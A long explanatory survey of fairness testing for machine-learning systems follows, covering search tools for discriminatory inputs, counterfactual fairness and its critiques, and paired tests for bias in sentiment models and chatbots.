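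*Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) presents AFT, which also approximates the system and uses the approximation to locate regions where discriminatory inputs are likely. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports one-hour runs of four black-box tools. AFT did best, ahead of a genetic search tool, ExpGA, and Themis found more discriminatory inputs than SG.

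These methods can work from decisions alone, so a tester can use them on a program that returns only "approve" or "deny". SG normally starts from training records, but it can start from random inputs instead. On one credit dataset, it found 420 discriminatory inputs in 1,000 tests when starting from training records and 310 when starting from random inputs. Themis found 44 in 598 tests.

### Following the system's scores

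Many systems calculate a score before they make a decision, and a tester who can see the score learns more from each test. Suppose a program approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5, and gives an applicant 0.72 as a white man and 0.58 as a Black man. The program approves both versions, so a search that uses only decisions finds no difference. But the scores differ by 0.14, and with the same gap, a slightly weaker applicant would be approved as a white man and rejected as a Black man.

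ExpGA, which Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, uses this gap to guide its search. It takes real records and uses LIME to rank attributes by how much they mattered to each decision. If a protected attribute ranks high enough, the record becomes a starting point for the search. The researchers set the cutoff so that about a fifth of records would qualify.

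A genetic algorithm then generates new applicants from these records. It calculates each applicant's fitness as the difference in score between two versions of that applicant with different protected values, and it is more likely to keep applicants with larger differences for the next round. It swaps some entries, such as occupation and number of children, between pairs of the applicants it keeps, and changes a few unprotected entries to similar values. After each round, ExpGA runs the paired test on every applicant and records those whose decision changes.

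Fan and colleagues gave each method an hour to test a neural network trained on census data, with gender as the protected attribute. ExpGA found 141,049 discriminatory inputs, and 28.7% of its tests succeeded. Aequitas found 1,797 and SG found 871. ADF found 24,974, even though it uses information from inside the network. ExpGA's genetic algorithm mattered more than its choice of starting points. When the researchers replaced the algorithm with random exploration from the same starting points, no success rate exceeded 6%.

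*MAFT* (2024) uses the system's scores to estimate a gradient, which describes how steeply the score rises or falls as each attribute changes. ADF and a later method, EIDIG, calculate the gradient from a neural network's weights. MAFT instead changes an attribute slightly, queries the system again and divides the change in score by the change in the attribute. The search can then follow the estimated slope much as ADF and EIDIG do. In the paper's comparison of six methods, MAFT is the only one rated both effective and efficient that also works without access to the model's internals. The estimate needs at least one extra query per attribute, so it takes many queries on a dataset such as MEPS15, a medical dataset with 137 attributes.

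Neither ExpGA nor MAFT works as designed on a system that returns only decisions. Without scores, ExpGA's fitness measure would be zero for every applicant who is not already a discriminatory input, and MAFT's estimated slope would be zero almost everywhere.

### Using the training data

A company testing its own model usually has the training data. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses this data to choose better starting points. The method, I&D, changes the protected attribute in every training record, for example recording men as women and women as men, and trains a second model on the altered data. Records on which the two models disagree are likely to be discriminatory inputs for the original model, and a paired test can confirm whether they are.

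On average, 41.5% of 1,000 starting points chosen by I&D were discriminatory, compared with 4.1% for random selection and 11.2% for selecting records from different clusters of the data. Better starting points helped Aequitas most. With limits on search length, it found an average of 123 discriminatory inputs from its usual starting points and 3,225 from those supplied by I&D. SG improved only from 371 to 415.

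*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses the data to guide the search. Its framework, CausalFT, builds a graph of which attributes influence which others and finds the unprotected attribute that the protected one affects most strongly. In census data, for example, age directly affects marital status. When testing for age discrimination, the search may then compare a single 23-year-old with a married 45-year-old, keeping their ages and marital statuses fixed while it varies everything else.

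Such a pair is not a paired test of age, since marital status may explain the difference in decisions. CausalFT therefore ends by searching data held out from training for a record that differs from one member of the pair only in age and receives a different decision. If it finds none, it discards the result.

Du and Chen added CausalFT to six existing search methods, including SG and ExpGA, and compared each with its original version. CausalFT gave better results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, though these count each run three times, once for each measure. The gains were often modest. For one neural network trained on census data, with gender as the protected attribute, the share of SG's inputs that were discriminatory rose from 22.6% to 24.8%, but ExpGA's fell from 26.7% to 24.9%.

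I&D and CausalFT treat the model as a black box but still require its training data or very similar data. An outside tester with only a login to a lender's website could not use them. ExpGA's problem statement also assumes that the tester has the training data, but its search needs only some realistic records to start from.

### What a count of discriminatory inputs leaves out

Papers usually compare these methods by the number of discriminatory inputs found in a fixed time, often an hour, or by the share of tests that find one. The two measures can give opposite rankings. In Fan and colleagues' test of the neural network, 12.3% of SG's tests succeeded, compared with 2.1% of Aequitas's. But SG's calculations were slow, so it ran 7,070 tests in the hour, while Aequitas ran 85,629 and found twice as many discriminatory inputs. The same trade-off may explain why SG easily beat Themis when each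 ran about 1,000 tests, but found fewer discriminatory inputs than Themis in an hour.

Time matters most to a developer running a model on a local computer. Someone who pays a vendor for each query would care more about the number of queries. Published test counts can understate that number. For example, Fan and colleagues counted only the inputs that a method checked for discrimination, not the queries that LIME makes to explain a decision.

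Near-duplicates also inflate the count. Suppose the program used by the lender with thresholds of $45,000 and $50,000 also refuses every woman from one small town. If the form records income to the dollar, a local search can find thousands of discriminatory inputs between the two thresholds, all due to the same fault. A method that found ten of these inputs and ten for women from the town would have a far lower count, but would be more useful to the developer because it would reveal both faults.

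Some counts may include duplicates. Agarwal and colleagues found that Themis repeated some tests and counted the repeats in its results, so they changed its code before making their comparison. The Aequitas paper gives the size of the input space as one million, of which 3.86%, or about 39,000 inputs, would be discriminatory for the fair SVM. Yet it also reports that 70.32% of the 357,375 inputs generated by the fully directed search were discriminatory, which is about 251,000. Either the search counted many inputs repeatedly or the paper understates the size of the input space.

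Du and Chen count each input only once, which removes copies but not near-copies. To compare variety, Fan and colleagues plotted 1,000 discriminatory inputs from each of four methods in two dimensions, with similar inputs close together. ExpGA's inputs covered the largest area. This is some evidence that ExpGA was not just finding the same fault repeatedly, although a plot cannot show how many separate faults there were.

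A count of discriminatory inputs also ignores severity. If changing an applicant's race moves her score from 0.51 to 0.49, the pair counts as much as one whose scores are 0.95 and 0.05. The count can include applicants who could not exist, a problem that methods such as LIMI try to address by generating inputs that resemble real data. Li and colleagues point out that methods that search for discriminatory inputs typically report that they exist without measuring differences between groups.

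For these reasons, a higher count does not always mean a more useful test, and random testing is still used. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), which tries to explain why programs discriminate, uses a version of Themis to find discriminatory inputs in neural networks.

### Retraining on the inputs found

Developers can add the discriminatory inputs to a model's training data and retrain it. Aequitas, a tool by Udeshi and colleagues, automates this. It first adds a random selection of the inputs it has found, equal to 1% to 2% of the original training data, and retrains the model. It then uses random samples to estimate the share of inputs that are discriminatory. If the share has fallen, it keeps the new model and tries adding 2% to 4%, then 4% to 8%, and so on until the share stops falling. Adding everything at once could harm the model, because inputs chosen for being discriminatory do not resemble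 the people in the original data.

| Model | Discriminatory inputs before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86 | 2.89 |
| SVM | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 8.84 | 6.68 |
| Decision tree | 0.48 | 0.027 |
| Ensemble | 7.73 | 6.06 |

The average reduction was 43.2%, but the decision tree and the ordinary SVM account for much of it. The other four models improved by 22% to 30%. The SVM's improvement is uncertain because its 95% confidence intervals before (0.14% to 0.51%) and after (0.09% to 0.14%) meet at 0.14%.

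Udeshi and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees a reduction. The guarantee comes from the stopping rule, which keeps a retrained model only if its estimated share of discriminatory inputs is lower. If the first attempt fails, the developer is left with the original model. The researchers do not report the retrained models' accuracy, so the table cannot show whether the fairer models made worse predictions.

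These estimates come from random samples, which matters because a retrained model might do well on the inputs it was trained on and still discriminate on others. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), a paper on ADF, also uses random samples to judge retraining.

Retraining may only partly succeed, even on the inputs already found. Ma and colleagues retrained neural networks on the discriminatory inputs that Aequitas had found from I&D's starting points, then tested the networks on these inputs and those from ordinary Aequitas. On average, 1,392 of 3,341 inputs, or 42%, were still discriminatory, although most of them had been in the new training data. The networks' average F1 score, a common measure of predictive performance, fell slightly, from 88.7% to 87.4%. Retraining worked better when I&D also picked starting points with different apparent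 reasons for the discrimination. The number of SG's test inputs that remained discriminatory then fell from 159 to 87.

Every added record also needs a label, and nobody knows whether an invented person earns more than $50,000. Ma and colleagues let four models vote on the label, and Udeshi and colleagues suggest a similar vote. But if all the models learned from the same biased records, their vote may reproduce the bias. Only a developer can retrain the model, so an outside tester can do no more than hand over the examples.

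### Getting the tools to run

Few of these tools are ready for a company to use. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness testing tools listed in the survey by Chen and colleagues. They allowed two hours to install each tool and get it working, about as long as they expected a professional tester to spend on a tool when choosing software for a project. Only five tools passed. Themis, Aequitas, ExpGA, fairCheck and MLCheck were among the 36 that failed.

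The reasons for failure included outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links and inadequate instructions. The five that passed still required knowledge of Python and machine learning, and four of them had received no updates since the research projects behind them ended. The fifth, scikit-fairness, is updated regularly, but it measures and reduces unfairness in models and does not search for discriminatory inputs.

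Two hours is a strict limit, and a specialist could get more of the tools to work. Du and Chen ran SG and ExpGA for their 2025 experiments, but they too left out some other search methods because the code would not run.

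## Does changing one attribute isolate its effect?

A paired test changes only a protected attribute. That change may be too small, because race affects other attributes, such as where people live and what they earn. The change may also turn a plausible applicant into one who could not exist.

### Proxies and omitted attributes

A program that never receives race as an input passes every paired test on race, even if it decides by postcode. Suppose a lender has had 100 white and 100 Black applicants, all equally able to repay. Of these, 80 white and 20 Black applicants live in the north of a city, and the rest live in the south. The lender's loan officers approved every white applicant and refused every Black one.

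The lender now trains a model on those decisions, but deletes race from the files and keeps only the postcode. The loan officers approved 80% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones, so the model learns to approve northern applicants and refuse southern ones. If the same people applied again, it would approve 80 white applicants and 20 Black ones. The group discrimination score falls from 100% under the loan officers to 60% under the model, but the causal discrimination score falls from 100% to zero.

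Leaving protected attributes out is known as *fairness through unawareness*. Chen and colleagues note that this policy is weak because it ignores proxies. Deleting the postcode too would help only if nothing else in the file, such as a school or an employer, differed by race. A tester who suspects a proxy can change the postcode instead of the race. Every answer would then change, which proves that the model uses postcodes. To show that this matters for race, the tester also needs to know the racial makeup of each postcode.

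Leaving race out can even create a gap that was not there before. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer can see the car but not the driver's temperament. To put invented numbers on this, suppose there are four equally common kinds of driver:

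| Driver | Car | Expected claims | Price based on colour | Price based on colour and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A, calm | grey | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Race A, aggressive | orange | $800 | $600 | $800 |
| Race B, calm | orange | $400 | $600 | $400 |
| Race B, aggressive | red | $800 | $800 | $800 |

Drivers of each race cost the insurer an average of $600. If it sets prices by car colour alone, drivers of race A pay an average of $500 and drivers of race B pay $700. If it also uses race, it can work out which owners of orange cars are aggressive, and everyone pays their expected cost.

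A paired test on race gives the opposite result. The price based on car colour passes because race is not an input, while the price based on both fails because changing the race of someone with an orange car moves the price from $800 to $400. An insurer that used this second formula would be openly charging by race, which paired tests are designed to catch. Whether the formula is unfair depends on whether fairness means ignoring race or correcting for its effects on the other data.

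### Changing what race would have changed

*Counterfactual fairness*, the standard that Kusner and colleagues propose, requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been if she had belonged to another group. Chen and colleagues contrast it with *causal fairness*, their name for the standard behind the ordinary paired test. Causal fairness changes the protected attribute alone, while counterfactual fairness also changes whatever the protected attribute affects. In symbols, a predictor *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if

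P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every other value *a′* of the protected attribute. Here *A* is the protected attribute, *X* the other recorded features and *U* the background factors that nobody recorded, such as temperament. The left side describes the person as she is. The right side describes the same person, with the same *U*, after a change of group has had its effects on *X*.

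Calculating the right side takes three steps, which the orange-car driver of race A illustrates.

1. Infer the background factors from the record. A race A driver with an orange car must be aggressive.
2. Change the protected attribute to race B.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. An aggressive driver of race B has a red car.

The price based on colour alone rises from $600 to $800, so it is counterfactually unfair. The price based on colour and race stays at $800, so it is counterfactually fair. The tester can still run the test with only the system's inputs and outputs, but needs a causal model to build the second record.

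Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions for designing a fair predictor. At the weakest level, the designer only has to know which features the protected attribute does not affect. The predictor uses only those features, but there may be few or none. The next level assumes that hidden factors influence the recorded features with some randomness. The strongest level specifies an exact equation for each feature, with an error term for what the equation doesn't explain.

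They tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. Their causal model assumed that race, sex and a hidden factor called "knowledge" all affect these results. A predictor that did not use race or sex still gave different predictions when they recalculated students' scores for another race. Changing sex made little difference, because the link between sex and the scores was weak in the model. The two counterfactually fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the predictor that ignored race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything.

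Those results assume that the causal model is right, which data cannot settle. As Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and even experiments on every variable would not single out one of them. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that the causal model adds little, because any counterfactually fair algorithm also gives each group the same rate of favourable outputs, and a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) argues against this, on the grounds that for any predictor with equal rates, a critic can pick a causal model that fits the data but under which the predictor is unfair. If so, the result of a counterfactual fairness test depends on the causal model chosen,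 and two testers with the same data could reach different verdicts.

Even with the right causal model, the tester has to decide which effects count as unfair. If race affects income, for example, the tester must choose whether the applicant's counterpart of another race should earn less. If income stays fixed, any disparity that arises through income is accepted as fair, while if it changes, even a sensible income requirement counts as unfair. Kusner and colleagues allow versions of their standard in which only some causal routes count as unfair, but people have to choose the routes.

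### Applicants who could not exist

Changing one field can also produce a nonsensical record. The US census data that many fairness tests use has a relationship field, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex of a married man produces a female husband. A model that has learned from male husbands and female wives may respond unpredictably to this record. If its prediction changes, the cause may be sex or the strange combination. An ordinary paired test cannot separate the two, because the combination appears only when the sex changes.

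Search methods can produce strange records before anyone changes a protected attribute. *RULER* (Tao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) objects that the search tools ADF and EIDIG may change an age from 50 to 10 while searching for a discriminatory input. Tao and colleagues had several models vote on a label for each generated record. For more than 40% of the records, the voted label differed from that of the record where the search started, and they concluded that these were not real discriminatory inputs. That conclusion goes too far, since a model that approves a ten-year-old boy and refuses an otherwise identical girl does respond to sex. The finding does show that the searches often ended at someone quite unlike the original person. Retraining a model on ADF's records with their original labels raised its share of discriminatory inputs for gender from 3.6% to 12.1%, whereas using the voted labels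 lowered it to 1.24%.

RULER alters training records, letting protected attributes take any valid value but keeping every other attribute within 1 of its original value. It changes a record in up to ten steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, and stops once the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the original record. RULER then trains the model on the altered records along with the real ones and repeats the process as the model changes. Across seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the average share of discriminatory inputs fell from 10.76% to 0.21%, while accuracy fell from 82.04% to 81.49%.

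RULER works well for repairing a model but provides poor evidence of discrimination, because the two records it compares can differ in more than a protected attribute. If it compares a man who works 40 hours a week with a woman who works 39, the hours may explain the different predictions. Tao and colleagues themselves used ordinary paired tests on random inputs to measure the improvement. Like Aequitas, RULER treats a change of 1 as small. It also needs gradients from inside the model, so an outside tester cannot use it.

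LIMI, a black-box method introduced by Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Latent Imitator*, is designed to start from realistic people. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into records, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. LIMI searches the generator's *latent space*, which is the space of all the lists it can take as input. A small move in this space tends to change several fields of a record together, in ways that keep the record plausible.

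1. It generates a million records and runs the system under test on them.
2. From the system's more confident answers, it finds a flat boundary in the latent space that roughly separates approvals from denials.
3. It moves each list of numbers straight to this boundary, and also tries a point slightly to either side.
4. It turns these points into records, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the output changes.

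Xiao and colleagues scored each method's discriminatory inputs by how closely the values, and the relationships between pairs of fields, matched the original data. LIMI scored between 80% and 83%, and six earlier methods scored between 41% and 74%. LIMI assumes that the tester has enough representative data to train a GAN, and that models' decision boundaries lie close to real people's data.

For tabular data, however, LIMI makes only the first record in each pair realistic. It creates the second by changing only the protected attribute, so a realistic record of a male husband can still become a record of a female husband. Xiao and colleagues justify this by noting that protected attributes had low average correlations with the other fields (0.09 in the census data). But the average can be low even when one correlation is strong, as it is between sex and the relationship field.

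*TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second record. The tool measures the *mutual information* between the protected attribute and each other field, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for unrelated fields, and in the census data it is 0.27 for sex and relationship. If no value exceeds 0.1, TabChange changes only the protected attribute. Otherwise it trains three neural networks. An encoder compresses each record into a code, a discriminator predicts the person's sex from the code, and a decoder rebuilds the record from the code and a stated sex. The encoder learns to leave out of the code what the discriminator could use to predict sex, so the decoder has to rely on the stated sex. To produce a female counterpart, TabChange encodes a man's record and decodes it as a woman's.

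Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods. A method succeeded on a record if the counterpart it generated obeyed patterns found in the data and no other method generated a closer counterpart that also obeyed them. TabChange had the highest success rate in eight of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, but in five of those eight it changed only the protected attribute. It used its neural networks in six combinations and had the highest success rate in only three of them. For sex in one American health-coverage dataset, the networks succeeded on 1.5% of records, compared with 97.4% for another method.

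The threshold of 0.1 is also unreliable. In a German credit dataset, TabChange classified sex and age as only weakly related to the other fields and changed them without changing the others, but more than half of the resulting records broke patterns in the data. Mutual information between pairs of fields can miss patterns that involve three or more fields, although some patterns in a dataset of 1,000 people may also be due to chance.

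TabChange does not need a causal model, but it still involves a choice about which other fields should change with the protected attribute, which a causal model would make explicit. It changes fields that are associated with the attribute in the data, whatever the reason. If women in the data work in lower-paid jobs, a man's female counterpart may be given a lower-paid job too. A lender that then refuses her may be responding to her pay rather than her sex. The experiments measured how realistic the counterparts were, but did not use them to test a decision system for discrimination.

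### All possible inputs or the likely ones?

A tester can avoid many strange records by choosing inputs from the operational profile, the range of inputs the software receives in use. Galhotra and colleagues note that a bank may care only about applications like those of its own customers. A score based on those applications is also easier to interpret as harm, because it estimates how many customers would get a different answer if the attribute were changed.

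The choice of inputs can change the result considerably. Xiao and colleagues measured discrimination on both random inputs and real records from the original datasets. For a neural network trained on census data, changing race altered the prediction for 7.13% of random inputs but 16.31% of real records, and changing age altered it for 10.72% and 26.92%. Random testing therefore understated the problem for real people by more than half. On the German credit data, the two figures for age were almost the same, at 41.96% and 42.17%. The gap in the census data may arise because many random records are so extreme that the model gives the same answer whatever the person's race.

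The case for testing the full input space is that past customers are a poor guide to future ones. A program might treat Black and white applicants alike at every income the bank usually sees, but not at the lower incomes it will see after opening a branch in a poorer town. A regulator that tests a product before anyone uses it has no operational profile. Rare types of applicant also carry little weight in a profile, though a refusal matters just as much to them. Themis has separate "apparent" scores for the operational profile, so a tester can report results for both the profile and the full input space.

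Impossible pairs can still occur when the tester starts from real records, because only the first member of each pair is a real person and the tester has to invent the second.

### Can race or sex change while all else stays fixed?

Being male is part of what the census category "husband" means, not a cause of being a husband. So when a test changes only a person's sex and produces a female husband, the problem isn't that the test left out a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that much of what researchers call the effects of race or sex is similarly *constitutive*: these features help make the category what it is.

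Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. A causal diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, and a researcher might use it to ask what would happen if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead. The researcher would be assuming *modularity*, meaning that one link can change while the rest of the system stays the same. But if Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is, removing them leaves a different religion, and nobody knows how people would treat its members. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which is then no longer water.

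Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual causal analysis holds department choice fixed and tests whether sex still affects admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so treating department choice as a separate effect of sex misdescribes what sex is.

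Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a similar case about race. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treated a white man, and experiments with matched applicants work in much the same way. However, everything about Murphy, including his education, speech and humour, developed while he lived as a Black man, so there is no white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same. Many statisticians had already objected that race cannot be a cause in an experiment because nobody can assign it to a person, but Kohler-Hausmann considers this practical obstacle secondary.

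She objects to the conclusion that such experiments isolate race. If slavery, segregation and other institutions created racial categories, race is more than skin colour or a word on a form. It also affects how people interpret an applicant's other traits, so two applicants with the same traits on paper differ in more than race. She adds that "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so deciding whether an act is discriminatory takes a moral argument about what the category means as well as a measured difference.

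### What the test manipulates

The main reply is that the experiment only needs to change the race that the decision-maker perceives, not the applicant's race. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin shift attention from the applicant to the decision-maker in this way. Experimenters can change perceived race in practice, and the change happens at a definite moment, so everything the applicant did earlier can stay fixed.

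The approach makes three strict assumptions: that every decision-maker understands the racial categories in the same way, that how they learn the applicant's race makes no difference, and that one decision-maker's perception does not affect another's decision. Kohler-Hausmann prefers to speak of *signalled* race, because an experimenter controls the name on a CV but not how an employer interprets it. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, also treats the manipulation of signals as central, but criticises both Greiner and Rubin's focus on perception and Kohler-Hausmann's rejection of counterfactual methods.

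Software with a race field meets these assumptions better than people do. The signal is the value in the field, the program receives it in the same form every time, and one run need not affect the next. Names and other indirect signals are less exact. Kusner and colleagues say that experiments with names change one aspect of race, how it is perceived, and see no contradiction in also calling race a cause.

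On the signal view, a paired test measures how the race entry affects the decision when the rest of the form stays the same. It correctly shows no such effect for the lender that uses postcodes. Under counterfactual fairness, the same test measures only the direct effect of race on the decision. A tester would also have to change some applicants' postcodes, and the lender would fail if the causal model includes an effect of race on where people live.

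In Kohler-Hausmann's view, a paired test measures the response to one marker of race. She does not reject such experiments, and different treatment within a pair can still support a charge of discrimination, but someone has to explain why acting on that marker is wrong. A similar argument might condemn the postcode rule, even though it treats both members of every pair alike, if living in a segregated district is part of what being Black means in that city.

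The disagreement matters most when a test finds no effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so those researchers' studies could discredit a claim of discrimination in court. For the lender that uses postcodes, a result of zero would correctly show that the race field had no effect, but it would not explain why 80 of the 100 Black applicants did not get a loan.

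## How are test inputs made for text, images and speech?

A tester can change an applicant's race on a loan form by editing one entry, but a film review, photograph or recording has no such entry. The tester has to put the protected attribute into the input, for example by naming or describing a person, and then make a second version that differs only in the person's group.

Much of the early work on text tested *sentiment analysis* software, which rates how positive or emotional a text is. The metamorphic relation for these programs is that a sentence about a sad woman should get the same rating if the woman is changed to a man.

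### Filling in templates

The simplest method is to fill in blanks in template sentences. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) uses 11 templates, filled with 40 first names, 20 phrases such as "my daughter", and words for anger, fear, joy and sadness. One resulting pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The 8,640 sentences make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

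The sentences were used to test 219 systems entered in a 2018 contest. The systems scored the strength of an emotion in a text, or how positive the text was, from 0 to 1. Contestants ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. Depending on the task, about 75% to 86% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. Most systems also gave sentences with African-American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy and positive feeling. The differences were mostly small, averaging 0.03 or less in systems with a consistent gender gap, but the largest was 0.34.

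Some entries that passed treated men and women less alike than entries that failed. For anger, 12 entries showed no statistically significant gender gap, yet their scores for individual pairs differed by about 0.04 on average in each direction. In the 34 entries that failed, the average differences were between 0.01 and 0.02. The larger differences were not statistically significant overall because they largely cancelled out, as they can in the group discrimination score.

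*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned template testing into a general tool called CheckList. One of its test types, the *invariance test*, changes an input in a way that should leave the answer the same (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). An invariance test that replaces "my son" with "my daughter" is a paired test. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs of all kinds as people without it.

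Results from templates depend heavily on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Measured bias fell by as much as 81% on one task and rose by as much as 162% on another. A tester who uses only one wording can't tell how much of the result is due to that wording.

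More recent models produce mixed results on the 2018 sentences. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) found that all the language models it tested rated emotions as slightly stronger for women. For race, one model consistently gave higher ratings to European-American names, while another gave slightly higher ratings to African-American names. A third rated anger and fear higher for African-American names, but joy and sadness lower.

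### Changing real text

Templates produce short, plain sentences that few people would write in a film review. *Mutation* instead alters real text. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that describes how "Jake with all his knowledge of the great outdoors didn't realize the danger". Changing "Jake" to "Julia" also requires changing "his" to "her" and, at the start of the next sentence, "He" to "She".

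BiasFinder makes these changes automatically.

1. It uses *named entity recognition* to find people's names, and *coreference resolution* to find the other words that refer to the same person.
2. It replaces those words with blanks, which turns the review into a template. If it cannot identify a suitable person, it skips the review.
3. It fills the blanks with names and pronouns of one gender, and then of the other.
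4. It runs the system under test on all the versions and records pairs that receive different ratings.

Asyrofi and colleagues tested five models trained on film reviews and five trained on tweets. The table gives the total number of split pairs for gender across the five models. MT-NLP is an earlier mutation tool.

| Method | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder | 42,349 | 124,417 |
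| MT-NLP | 4,530 | 4,028 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 22,942 | 2,110 |

BiasFinder's lead on film reviews is less impressive than it looks, because it found fewer than twice as many split pairs as the corpus did, using 153,866 texts to the corpus's 8,400. Counting pairs also overstates the number of separate faults. When BiasFinder tests for occupation bias, it makes 79 versions of each review. If a model rates 40 of them positive and 39 negative, that one review yields 1,560 split pairs.

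Mutation can also produce nonsense. BiasFinder changed the "driver of the tour car" in one review to the "secretary of the tour car". As with the female husband, the odd wording may then explain a changed rating. Two native speakers scored samples of the texts for fluency from 1 to 3. The average was 2.61 for BiasFinder's gender changes and 2.03 for MT-NLP's, but only 1.77 for BiasFinder's occupation changes.

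### Sampling sentences from a grammar

A *grammar* here is a set of rules for building sentences. One rule might define a sentence as "The", an occupation, "feels" and an emotion, while other rules list the permitted occupations and emotions. The tool chooses at random from each list, but sets the protected attribute deliberately to make a pair. The tester doesn't need a collection of real texts and can cover a new attribute by editing a rule.

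*Astraea* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) used this method to generate "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's sentiment service gave the CEO's sentence a clearly negative score of −0.7 and the cleaner's +0.6. Discrimination law does not generally protect occupation, but the cleaner's score is an obvious error because neither sentence is positive.

ASTRAEA runs tests in two phases. The first uses random inputs. The second makes more use of words that appeared unusually often in the first phase's failures, which raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. Across both phases, ASTRAEA ran about 573,000 tests on 18 systems and found about 102,000 failures, or 18%. As with the guided searches for tabular data, this rate depends partly on which inputs the tool selected.

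The systems rated sentiment, filled in missing words, and worked out whom pronouns refer to. In one pronoun test, a farmer tells a baker that a document has been signed. One system, AllenNLP, linked "he" to the farmer but failed to do the same for "she".

A grammar check accepted 97.4% of ASTRAEA's sentences. In a study with 205 participants, the sentences scored 81% as high as human-written ones for making sense. But *GenFair* (2025), which presents a newer test generator, argues that ASTRAEA's grammars do not reflect how people use language well.

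### Asking about groups

Chatbots produce open-ended replies, so a tester can ask them about groups directly. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 841 social groups and 8,110 properties that people attribute to groups, mostly from existing datasets of stereotypes and social media posts. Their tool, BiasAsker, combines the two lists into questions, pairing "Do you agree that men are smart?" with "Do you agree that women are smart?"

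Combining every group with every property would give 6.8 million combinations, each with several possible questions. Wan and colleagues used only about 30,000 questions for each of the six systems they could query automatically, and 1,800 for each of the four they had to query by hand. They often replaced an insult with its opposite, because chatbots that refuse to say which of two groups is more stupid may still say which is smarter.

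BiasAsker measures two kinds of bias. *Absolute bias* occurs when a system ranks one group above another, for example by agreeing that men are smarter than women. *Relative bias* is how much the system's rate of agreement with statements about a single group varies from group to group. A program detects agreement by looking for phrases such as "of course", and it matched human judgements on 93% of a sample of 2,600 replies.

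Jovi, the assistant on Vivo phones, had the highest rate of absolute bias, at about 33%. GPT-3 scored 25%, and the average was 20%. These rates can overstate prejudice, because a chatbot that agrees with everything will agree both that men are smarter than women and that women are smarter than men, and both replies count as biased. BiasAsker therefore also reports how often the replies favour each group, which would be half the time for such a chatbot.

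Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the questions. *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) presents 120,640 pairs of prompts written by GPT-4o mini on 1,438 topics. One pair asks how "ease of employment" affects men and how it affects women. An accurate answer might well differ between the two, so this pair lacks the simple oracle that "My daughter feels devastated" has. In a demonstration with ten pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers differed in emphasis and wording, but some of that could be the random variation between any two answers from a language model.

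*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale and Catolino, 2025) handles differences in wording by comparing the meanings of the two answers against a similarity threshold. Parziale and Catolino report that their framework, CAFFE, covers more kinds of bias and detects unfair behaviour more reliably than existing metamorphic methods.

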